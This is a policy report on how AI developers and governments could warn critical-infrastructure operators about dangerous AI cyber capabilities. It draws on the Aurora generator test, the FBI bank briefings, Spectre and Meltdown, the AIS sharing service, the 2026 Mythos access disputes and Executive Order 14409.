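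FERC thought the survey lacked the detail to show whether the danger had passed, because NERC had not asked which facilities a company was protecting or how. In February 2008, FERC's staff began interviewing utilities for six to eight hours each. That September, Representative Rick Boucher reported that 23 of 30 utilities had not complied with the advisory (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats*, 2008). One had a ten-year schedule for work that NERC wanted done within 180 days, and another had never changed the factory-set passwords on its control computers. The sample is small, but the finding is more reliable than NERC's because FERC's staff asked for details.

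#### Why so few acted

One reason was that utilities did not know enough about the attack. By May 2008, FERC's staff had interviewed more than 20 of them and found that none had ignored the advisory, but all had asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to stop it. They had interpreted the threat differently, so their responses varied. James Langevin, who chaired the hearing, blamed DHS for not providing more technical details.

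The messages were also inconsistent. According to Roxey, the account of the danger sometimes changed as it passed from technical experts to policy staff, and some people still said the attack was too difficult to matter. He recommended bringing the technical experts to every briefing.

Some utilities may have feared that hardware meant to protect generators would itself disrupt the grid. Cooper Industries made such a device, but FERC's staff believed that few companies used it, because they needed to test its reliability first and because of supply problems. The Defense Department later supported trials at two utilities to show that such hardware would not cause disruptions.

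A utility can change a factory password without a secret briefing, so missing information does not explain everything. The advisory was voluntary, and Weiss adds that it was tied to a standard whose loopholes let companies avoid the work. Better content would probably have helped willing utilities much more than unwilling ones.

#### The leaks

The secrecy lasted less than four months after the advisory. By the October hearing, CNN had reported the test and a video of the generator was public. SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* describes the video as leaked, while EPRI writes that DHS officials released it. Langevin later complained of "press leaks", which supports the magazine's version. By the time of the hearing, the nuclear plants had probably finished only their 60-day measures, and the 180-day period for them and other power companies ran until December.

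Attackers could learn from the video that the idea worked, but it would have done little to help them reach another generator's controls. Roxey testified that nobody had yet needed the emergency steps. Publicity may have helped the defence. On the day of the hearing, Langevin and a colleague asked FERC to investigate whether utilities had acted, and a DHS official told the committee that such hearings make owners pay attention.

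DHS itself caused another leak seven years later. In May 2014 Ainslie asked the department for records about Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign unrelated to the generator (Ainslie 2014, *Operation Aurora*). On 3 July DHS sent back about 840 pages on the Idaho test instead. SecurityWeek reported that many were weekly reports from 2007, and DHS declined its request for comment. Weiss thought the vast majority of the pages were of little interest, "but unfortunately not all" (Control Global's *Aurora and DHS*).

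The mistake gave some support to a fear utilities had expressed in 2008. They had been reluctant to give FERC details of their defences because federal agencies had limited legal power to keep such information from people who did not need it. A developer that briefs a government agency should assume that the agency will keep its slides for years, and that an official who knows nothing about the subject may have to decide whether to release them.

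### Proving a threat and enabling a fix

The generator test proved that a cyberattack could cause physical damage. An engineer at a utility needed to know other things, such as whether the company's own equipment was exposed, which settings to change, and whether the change might cause a blackout.

An operator that saw the generator break in the 2007 test had proof of the threat more than three years before it had a full account of the remedy. That account came in 2010, when NERC issued a new recommendation with detailed engineering data. Power Magazine reported that it offered options that companies could "develop and test in their own environments". Companies also had to report their progress by 13 December and every six months after that until they had finished.

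Deciding what to share is difficult because the same information can help both defenders and attackers. An attacker who learned which breakers to protect could work out which ones to target. NERC's chief executive told the House Committee on Homeland Security that both government and industry struggled to distinguish information that helps companies act from information that "actually expands the vulnerability".

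The restrictions in the Aurora case were probably too tight. The public record of the May 2008 hearing lists the short-term measures from the restricted advisory. Several are routine, such as training staff, protecting access information and sealing unused ports. DHS could have told every utility to do those things without mentioning generators. The technical explanation needed protection, but the people who had to act on it needed more detail than they got.

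A live session with a model such as Mythos can leave the same gap, so it needs a follow-up written for engineers.

### What developers promise to share

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. One was to share information with other companies and governments about safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two researchers had agreed on about 76% of the scores, and they differed on the rest partly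 because the commitments were so vague.

Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part in a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% |
| Takes part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |

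The perfect score for joining a forum means little, because every company got it for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and the researchers could not tell whether members used the consortium to tell each other about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the government indicator, because both had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Testimony to Congress and sales to government agencies did not count.

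The 12.5% probably understates what companies shared. A company that briefed officials in confidence and published nothing about it would have scored zero. The indicators also leave out operators, so a developer could have met all four without speaking to a power company or a hospital.

More recent promises are in the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median score for risk governance, which included transparency towards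 outsiders, was 20%.

The companies lost marks for vague wording. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders cannot predict what a company will do under such a clause or show afterwards that it broke its promise. Similar wording would weaken a promise to warn governments. A company that "may" notify an agency has kept its word even if it never does, and one that "aims to" notify can say that it tried. Outsiders could check a promise to tell a named agency within five days of a particular test result.

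Nobody knows exactly what future models will do, so a company has a practical reason to leave its technical response open. It could still commit to a date and a recipient for the warning. It may avoid doing so because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a clause worded with "may" is hard to violate.

The scores measure written commitments, so they do not show how companies behave. Anthropic privately warned many more people about Mythos than were covered by the agreement that earned it a point from Wang and colleagues. Companies also revise their frameworks, so a score from December 2025 may not match the current text. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

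### A briefing for a water utility

A hypothetical water utility serves 150,000 people. It has two treatment plants, several dozen pumping stations and one employee in charge of security. A small supplier provides the utility's control software and logs in remotely to maintain it. An AI developer finds that its new model can take over similar systems in tests, and arranges a briefing.

The utility can act if it learns the following:

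- what the model did in the tests, in a sentence or two, and which defences stopped it
- which of the utility's products have known flaws, if any, and whether the supplier has heard about them
- what to do first, and which measures require shutting down a plant
- the earliest and the most likely date by which attackers will have the same ability, and how sure the developer is
- whether it may pass all this on to its plant engineers and its supplier, and whom to call with questions

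Knowing which defences worked helps the utility decide where to start. Given the British results for Mythos, the security manager should check the barrier between office computers and plant equipment before buying anything. The next job might be to limit the supplier's remote access to the hours when someone is expecting it, and to replace any default passwords. None of this requires a shutdown. For jobs that do, the manager needs to know when attackers are likely to catch up. If that is by January and the plant closes for maintenance in March, the manager has a reason to ask for an earlier closure.

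The utility does not need working attack code or the instructions the developer gave the model. Nobody on its staff has time to study them, and they are what an attacker would most like to steal. It also does not need the model's scores against its competitors, flaws in products it does not own, or the names of other exposed utilities.

A defender can stop an attack while knowing little about its method. In 2000 an Australian man used stolen radio equipment to send commands to sewage pumping stations, which released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks. NERC later explained to Congress how its standards would have stopped a similar attack on the power grid. The operator would have removed the stolen equipment from its list of authorised devices, which an engineer can do without knowing what the commands were, and its systems would then have rejected them.

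A demonstration would be useful mainly for persuading the board that approves the money. Public cases like this one may be persuasive enough, and they carry no risk of a leak.

The developer could split the material between two documents. A short one for the board would give the general claim, the likely dates and the cost of acting. A restricted one for the engineers and the supplier would name the affected products and the settings to change. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, did something similar in 2008 after it inspected the Tennessee Valley Authority, the country's largest public power company. It published 19 recommendations and put another 73, with details of specific weaknesses, in a report with limited distribution.

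## Who is told, and who is left out

The water utility in this example gets a briefing only if a developer thinks to invite it, and most developers have probably never heard of a utility that size. Keeping a warning private leaves out nearly everyone. A developer can choose the few recipients by several criteria, which often conflict.

### Choosing recipients

| Criterion | Reason to use it | Who tends to benefit |
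|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Those in most danger need the most time | Operators with old equipment and few staff, such as small utilities, rural hospitals and community banks |
| Reach | One fix to common software can protect millions of users | Makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services |
| Ability to act | A warning does little for someone who cannot use it | Organisations with large security teams and budgets |
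| Ability to keep a secret | A leak would help attackers | Organisations with cleared staff, lawyers and experience of embargoes |
| Nationality | The law may forbid sharing abroad, or a foreign recipient may tell its own government | Organisations in the developer's country and its close allies |
| Commercial ties | Contracts and contacts already exist | The developer's customers and suppliers |

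A developer that chose whom to brief by exposure alone would start with small operators, but it would start with large technology companies and banks under most of the other criteria.

A big bank that already buys a developer's models has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and each side knows whom to call. A developer in a hurry can therefore end up with a briefing list made up of its own customers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it chose them for these practical reasons or to reward them for their business.

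Secrecy also gets harder to maintain as the list of recipients grows. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200, roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing before and after its June expansion. The US has tens of thousands of water systems, so no developer could brief them all and expect the briefing to stay confidential.

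Choosing by the number of people at risk also favours large organisations. Anthropic estimated that number at 100 million or more for most of its June partners, far above the 150,000 people a smaller utility might serve. But 700 utilities of that size together serve 105 million people, and an attacker with a cheap and capable model might be able to go after many of them at once.

Small operators can also matter more than their size suggests. Community banks, which generally have less than $10 billion in assets, make about 15% of US bank loans but around 70% of agricultural loans, according to American Banker's *Community banks are vital to the economy. Lawmakers should act like it*. If many of them stopped working at once, farmers would have trouble borrowing even if every large bank stayed open.

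A briefing takes time, and a recipient that lacks the means to act may waste it. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, argue that warnings accomplish little unless someone has the authority, resources and responsibility to act. This is a better argument for sending help along with the warning than for briefing only organisations that can already act, since a small operator's lack of staff is part of what makes it exposed.

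A developer also does not need to apply the same criteria to organisations receiving a warning as to those getting access to a model. Anthropic had good reason to impose security requirements on Glasswing partners, because a thief who broke into a partner's account could use Mythos to attack others. A leaked warning would usually do much less damage, so a developer can brief far more organisations than it trusts with the model.

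### One-day clearances for bank staff

In September 2012 attackers began denial-of-service attacks on major US banks, flooding their websites with traffic, and customers sometimes could not reach their accounts. By 10 April 2013 the FBI had counted more than 200 attacks on 46 institutions, according to NAFCU's *DDoS attacks on U.S. institutions to continue* (2013).

The FBI gave bank staff one-day security clearances so that it could share classified information about the attackers. On 19 March 2013, more than 300 chief information security officers joined a secure video briefing from 33 FBI field offices, according to *Cybersecurity*, the Senate testimony of the FBI's cyber chief (Demarest, 2014). By July 2014, the FBI had given about 36 classified briefings on the attacks to financial institutions and government agencies.

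Other accounts of the early briefings differ. A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2013) describes "scores" of executives at more than 40 field offices in April. *Cybersecurity* (McFeely, 2013), testimony by another FBI official, mentions executives of more than 40 banks. Some of these accounts may describe different sessions. Only Demarest's gives an exact date.

The choice of recipients was relatively easy because the attackers had already shown which banks they were targeting. The clearances also meant that people who needed to know were not excluded for lack of one. Schwartz (2013) notes in *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* that President Obama had ordered officials in February 2013 to speed up clearances for infrastructure staff. Still, the first classified briefing came six months after the attacks began.

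The most practical information went to a much larger group. The FBI and DHS sent out the internet addresses of computers used in the attacks, which banks could then block. McFeely testified that they had released nearly 168,000 addresses since October 2012 and shared them with more than 130 countries. He told Reuters that the classified sessions covered "who was behind the keyboards". The sessions also let banks compare defences.

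An engineer could do more with the addresses than with the attackers' names. But Schwartz reported in May 2013 that banks still could not fully block the attacks after spending millions of dollars on countermeasures. The FBI did at least restrict only the part of its warning that seemed to need secrecy, so a bank that wasn't at the briefing could use the rest.

### The 2022 warnings about Russia

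US agencies began a similar effort in autumn 2021, months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They held classified and unclassified briefings for hundreds of infrastructure owners and operators. In mid-March 2022, they briefed more than 100 companies on new intelligence that Russia was exploring cyberattacks on US infrastructure.

These figures come from Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022). Later in the briefing, she said that "several hundred" companies had attended that week, without explaining the difference.

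The agencies chose companies and sectors for which they had seen "preparatory activity", which Neuberger said could include scanning websites or hunting for vulnerabilities. On 21 March the White House gave everyone else an unclassified warning and a list of defensive steps. Neuberger would not name the sectors that had received classified details, but urged even those facing no specific threat to take the defensive steps.

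Operators without an invitation therefore waited about a week and heard less. The delay probably did them little harm, because Neuberger said attackers were still getting in through known flaws that already had patches, which any company could apply without classified intelligence. The government also offered practical help through local FBI offices, which even a small company with no security team could use. By comparison, power and water companies waited eight weeks after the Mythos announcement for an offer of access.

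A developer could copy the two-stage approach, giving details to a few and a general warning to everyone else soon afterwards, but it would have to choose the few differently. In both the bank attacks and the Russian case, officials could look for signs of what attackers were doing. If nobody has yet used a new AI capability in an attack, a developer has to estimate who is exposed based on the equipment and software they use, and it may know little about either.

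### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in processor chips that can let a program read data it should not see. They affected almost every modern computer. In June 2017 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, told the chipmaker Intel about them. Project Zero normally allows 90 days for repairs before publishing a flaw, but it extended this embargo to 9 January 2018. The news leaked on 3 January.

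In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said that before the leak it had told only companies that could help protect users. A core group developed the fixes. Intel then gave some customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, what they needed to test and install them. It had to involve these companies because it mostly sells components, and other firms deliver the updates to users.

The result alarmed Congress. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo were among the first Intel told, and that the Senate Commerce Committee confirmed Huawei had also known before the public. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws from the public disclosure. MeriTalk quotes the committee's chairman, John Thune, as saying that IBM was the only company that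 reported contacting the US government beforehand.

Defense One (2018) reported that witnesses told the committee the Chinese companies had probably passed the information to officials in Beijing. This was an inference, but if it was right, a foreign intelligence service had months to use the flaws before US agencies knew to look for them. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but it had not done so by 3 January, so they would have had at most six days' notice.

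Intel chose whom to tell by technical role, which was reasonable for writing a fix but left out organisations that had to defend themselves. Strictly excluding companies by nationality would have caused another problem, because Lenovo's customers needed updates too. Even Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". Intel could have added the US government to the list without removing anyone, though this would have somewhat increased the risk of a leak.

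Infrastructure operators also found out only when everyone else did. When the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked about healthcare and energy, Intel replied that the risk to most industrial control systems was probably low because they don't run unfamiliar programs. It added that telling the people who maintain such equipment would not have sped up fixes and would have made a leak more likely.

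Intel's answer concerns how quickly companies can write a fix, but operators also need time to install it. Thune and Greg Walden, chairman of the House committee, argued that late notice increases the risk for companies that must test patches extensively, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). Testing mattered in this case because one round of updates made computers restart and another patch introduced a new vulnerability, CyberScoop reports. A hospital told only that an important update was coming could have reserved staff and test machines in December.

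Choosing whom to invite by who can write the fix is less useful for a capability briefing than for a chip flaw, which only the chip's maker and a limited group of other companies can repair. If a model can find flaws in many kinds of software, almost every software maker has a claim to an invitation, as does every operator that wrote its own software.

### Governments outside the United States

In 2026, access depended much more on nationality. The first organisations with access to Mythos were mainly American, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The British government also had access, but this did not automatically extend to the country's operators, and UK banks were still waiting at the end of May.

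The EU took longer than Britain to get anything. On 6 May officials from the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were due to discuss Mythos at the European Parliament. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the parliament, called Anthropic's absence "extremely worrying".

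OpenAI offered the Commission its new model at around the same time. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the company's talks, said OpenAI wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The offer gave European officials an alternative to Mythos and gave OpenAI a chance to build ties with them.

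At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. heise online reports that one issue was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. A foreign agency that uses the model to test its networks may have to trust an American company with details of their weaknesses.

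Other countries gained access through individual organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a report that the June expansion included organisations in Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several European countries. Anthropic did not name the partners. A country's place on the list shows only that at least one organisation there was offered access, so a Japanese or Indian power company cannot use it to judge its own chances.

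#### The June order

The US order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June formally restricted access by nationality. It applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban covered citizens of allied countries, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The government did not publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, so foreign operators could not read the rule that affected them.

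Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the technology company Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, but reports that ENISA was left without access. ENISA had been negotiating terms only days earlier, so it is unclear whether it had used any version by then. On 26 June Anthropic said it was restoring Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). Foreign users had to wait at least until the government lifted the controls.

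ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, an EU spokesman said in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA therefore had a strong model for at least part of the summer, despite the Mythos delay. But both suppliers are American, so using models from both does not protect a foreign agency from another US export order.

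Foreign operators should not rely on access to US models, because it may end suddenly. A German water company that plans to use one to check its control software also needs a way to do so without it. It can ask its national authority to share test results, since findings about which defences stopped the model remain useful after access ends.

Excluding foreigners can hurt operators in the US as well. American plants use industrial controllers from Siemens of Germany and Schneider Electric of France. If a nationality rule kept those companies' engineers from using a strong model to look for flaws in their own products, American plants would be running controllers with flaws that the engineers might otherwise have fixed.

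### Commercial advantage and protection downstream

Early access can be worth money, even if nobody trades shares on the news. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn what Mythos-class attacks look like while rivals without the model had to guess. A large bank could repair its systems before a smaller competitor knew what to look for. Anthropic could gain too, since partners would have to pay for Mythos after using up their free allowance and might come to depend on it.

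The list of launch partners fits this charge, but it would probably look similar if Anthropic had chosen them only by how many people they reach. Anthropic described the partners as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. Anyone who uses the partners' software, including rural hospitals and the partners' competitors, gets the fixes without an invitation.

For that reply to hold, the maker has to find the flaw and ship a fix, and the operator has to install it. How far this protects an operator depends on the system:

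| System | What early access for large software makers does for the operator |
|---|---|
| Office computer that updates itself | Protects it soon after the fix is ready |
| Standard software that needs testing before each update | Protects it once testing is done, which may take weeks or months |
| Custom-built software | Protects the standard parts underneath, but not the custom code |
| Industrial equipment that nobody can patch | Leaves the flaw in place, though fixes to surrounding systems may make it harder to reach |

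The reply is strong for office computers but weaker for software that operators must test before updating. For that software, a fix can create a temporary danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the maker repaired. An operator that updates within a day benefits from the fix, but one that must wait for a maintenance shutdown keeps running a flaw that is now easier to find. Advance notice of the fix's release date would help that operator more than being a customer of a Glasswing partner.

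Banks have the same problem with systems they built or adapted decades ago. Costin Raiu, a security researcher, said Mythos "would have a field day finding exploits" in old IBM-built banking systems, according to bne IntelliNews. Fixing a current operating system does not repair a bank's own code. The large banks that tested Mythos in April could examine such code themselves, but a community bank would have to rely on a supplier that might not have access to Mythos.

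Giving the model to more large software makers would not help much if there is already a backlog of repairs. By June, Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to disclosing, verifying and patching them, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. A small supplier of pump controllers may have only a few engineers to do all three, and its customers may have nobody to install the patches.

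Operators have to isolate, closely monitor or replace equipment that cannot be patched. They can start any of these as soon as they hear the warning, so there is little reason to make them wait for software makers to finish their patches. They do need to know which equipment to isolate first, and a specialist such as Dragos can study a common controller once and advise many plants.

Government departments could do similar work for operators too small to hire such a firm. In April the US departments of Energy and the Treasury, which help protect the power grid and the financial system, did not yet have Mythos. Axios reported that access would help such civilian agencies see where companies and local governments were vulnerable and help them prepare. Giving a place to a department or specialist that serves hundreds of small operators would probably protect more unpatchable equipment than giving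 it to another large bank.

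## The channels that carry a warning

Once a developer has decided what to share and with whom, it has to choose how to send the warning. Suppose the developer in the water-utility example finds that its model can take over control software like the utility's. It could phone the utility, send the warning to the water industry's ISAC, take it to a government agency that then classifies it, or report it to a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse is a central body that receives vulnerability reports, checks and ranks them, and sends out fixes.

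| Channel | Who hears first | Who edits the warning | How long it takes | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | People the developer already knows | Only the developer | Hours, if the developer has a contact | With the person who took the call |
| ISAC | The centre's analysts | The analysts, often with industry experts | About three months in the Aurora case | At companies that are not members |
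| Classified government channel | Officials, then operators' staff with clearances | The agency that classified it | Up to six months in known cases | With staff who may not tell their own engineers |
| Clearinghouse | The people who sort incoming reports | Those people and the software's maker | Unknown for the US clearinghouse of 2026 | At the maker, if it has no fix |

### A direct call

A direct call is quick because nobody has to approve or rewrite the warning. The people who ran the tests can answer the security manager's questions themselves. This avoids a problem from the Aurora case, where the account of the danger sometimes changed as it passed from technical experts to policy staff.

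The drawback is that nobody else can add what the developer leaves out. The Australian operators, for example, could not tell from their meeting with Anthropic that anything was missing.

Calls also take too long when there are many operators. A team making 50 calls a day would need 400 working days to reach 20,000 water systems. A utility with only one security employee may not pass the warning on if that person is on leave, or has signed a confidentiality agreement that rules out telling the software supplier.

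### Through an ISAC

A developer that uses an ISAC sends one report to the centre, with a Traffic Light Protocol label, instead of contacting thousands of operators. The centre's analysts remove details that could identify a victim or help an attacker, compare the report with others, and add advice for their sector. The centre then sends the result to its members. It can also share the result with other sectors' centres through the National Council of ISACs, as IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, describes in its post *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

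The editing takes time but can add details an AI developer doesn't know, such as which settings a water plant can change without shutting down. In the Aurora case, industry teams and laboratory experts spent about three months writing instructions, which most power companies then got on the same day.

If the developer marks a report TLP:RED, the analysts are not allowed to pass it to any member without permission, so the warning may never reach an operator. Without that label, the report goes to the members, but a small utility that never joined has to wait until someone publishes it. A developer is also more likely to know the technology industry's centre than the water industry's, so its warning may have to pass through two centres before it reaches a water plant.

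### Through a classified channel

In a classified channel, the developer tells an agency, which classifies the warning. Officials then have to find people with clearances at the affected companies and bring them to a secure room or video link. Those people cannot tell their engineers what they heard unless the agency also writes an unclassified version.

Few people in industry have the clearance to attend classified briefings. CISA tracked 1,991 active clearances for private-sector staff in 2024, up from 1,819 the year before, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The US recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so an even split would give each about 124 cleared people. Other agencies may have cleared more, but a water utility with one security employee probably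 has no cleared staff.

One non-federal organisation told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. This is a single account in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), but the delay was similar in the bank attacks of 2012, when six months passed before the first classified briefing. By September 2025, CISA was holding monthly classified threat briefings for infrastructure organisations. A warning that just misses one briefing could be delayed four weeks, unless officials call a special session.

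The 2022 warnings about Russia show that the channel can work faster. Officials gave classified briefings that March and issued public advice about a week later. An agency could do this routinely by writing the classified and unclassified versions at the same time.

### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The most detailed figures on a US sharing channel concern Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA created in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Participants use it to exchange indicators, which are computer-readable details of threats such as an attacker's internet address, along with defensive measures. DHS OIG published these yearly figures:

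| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
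| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The inspector general audited the decline in September 2024. The number of indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the auditors did not name the agency and attributed its departure to "unspecified security concerns" about moving information into AIS. That agency had shared about 9 million indicators, almost exactly the drop in the total between 2021 and 2022. Its departure therefore explains the decline better than poor outreach, to which FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes it.

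Poor outreach may have contributed more to the loss of participants. The auditors found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping them, and that it had paused its promotion of AIS in May 2022 without explanation. CISA had planned to advertise the service through an online marketplace, but it reorganised its offices and never launched the marketplace. One major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research.

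The pause cannot explain most of the departures, though, because the number of participants fell from 304 to 150 between 2020 and 2021, before the pause began. A longer neglect of outreach might explain them, but the auditors could not interview CISA's senior managers, so the main cause is still unclear.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It contributed 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection, adding more than 4 million to each. Without it, the year's total would have been below 2.3 million.

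None of these numbers measures whether AIS made anyone safer. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation was growing. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard back from ten, all private organisations. The ten found AIS useful, but organisations that value a service are probably more likely to answer questions about it. The participant count may understate the service's reach, because some participants are ISACs that can pass indicators on to their members.

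AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or nearly $10,000 for each participant in 2024. CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close the service and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by 30 June 2026.

AIS is poorly suited to capability briefings because they contain no indicators to share. Its history is still relevant because a channel for capability warnings would depend on even fewer sources. Only a handful of companies build the strongest models, and if one stopped briefing, operators could lose a large share of their warnings at once.

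### Counting briefings

For its 2023 report, GAO examined 14 federal agencies that used a total of 11 methods to share cyber threat information with infrastructure operators. According to data GAO published with the report, all 14 held threat briefings, but only three used systems that detect or block intrusions. CISA and the FBI served every sector, and each of the other 12 agencies concentrated on its own sector.

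GAO also asked the agencies and seven organisations outside the federal government what hindered information sharing. MeriTalk lists the six most common answers as too little money, security concerns, late information, information that nobody could act on, weak ties between organisations, and too little voluntary sharing. Thirteen of the 14 agencies had begun to address these problems, but all 14 admitted they had not fully solved them.

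The government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy included eight initiatives related to information sharing, but none had a measure of outcomes, so the government could not tell whether they were helping. GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity adviser, set such measures. The director's office agreed with the finding but not with the recommendation. GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the mix of central and sector channels was the best one and whether to retire some channels. CISA agreed, then responded mainly with evidence of additional briefings. GAO still lists both recommendations as open.

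An agency can easily count the briefings it gave and the people who came. A better measure of a capability briefing would be the number of days between the developer's discovery and the day a water utility restricts its supplier's remote access. In the Aurora case, FERC learned how little some utilities had done only after its staff interviewed them for hours. This kind of measurement therefore takes a lot of staff time, but an agency could do it for a sample of operators.

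Compliance with the law is also a weak sign that information sharing is working. According to GAO, all seven agencies with duties under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had developed the required sharing policies, yet participation in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) fell by more than half after 2020.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that several experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. It lists better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers, without recommending any over the others. It also notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. An ISAC that gets warnings from two developers therefore has no common scale for deciding which is more urgent.

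### Executive Order 14409

The US government set up a formal process for dangerous models in the summer of 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Anthropic extended Glasswing. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities.
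2. The NSA director consults other officials and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its capabilities are above a certain threshold.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

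The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so a power company that becomes a trusted partner could wait a month while only the government has access. The order also sets no minimum time between the partners' access and general release. A developer could follow every step and give its partners only one week before general release. The power and water companies in Glasswing's second group had at most a week.

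#### What is voluntary

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Developers can withhold access but not refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may not find out how its model scored.

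The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that voluntary access leaves a gap if a major developer declines to provide it. It also warns that federal systems holding details of models and threats would attract attackers. The June order that led Anthropic to shut off two models gave developers another reason for caution, and the briefing suggests that Congress examine how such actions affect companies' compliance.

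#### What remains secret

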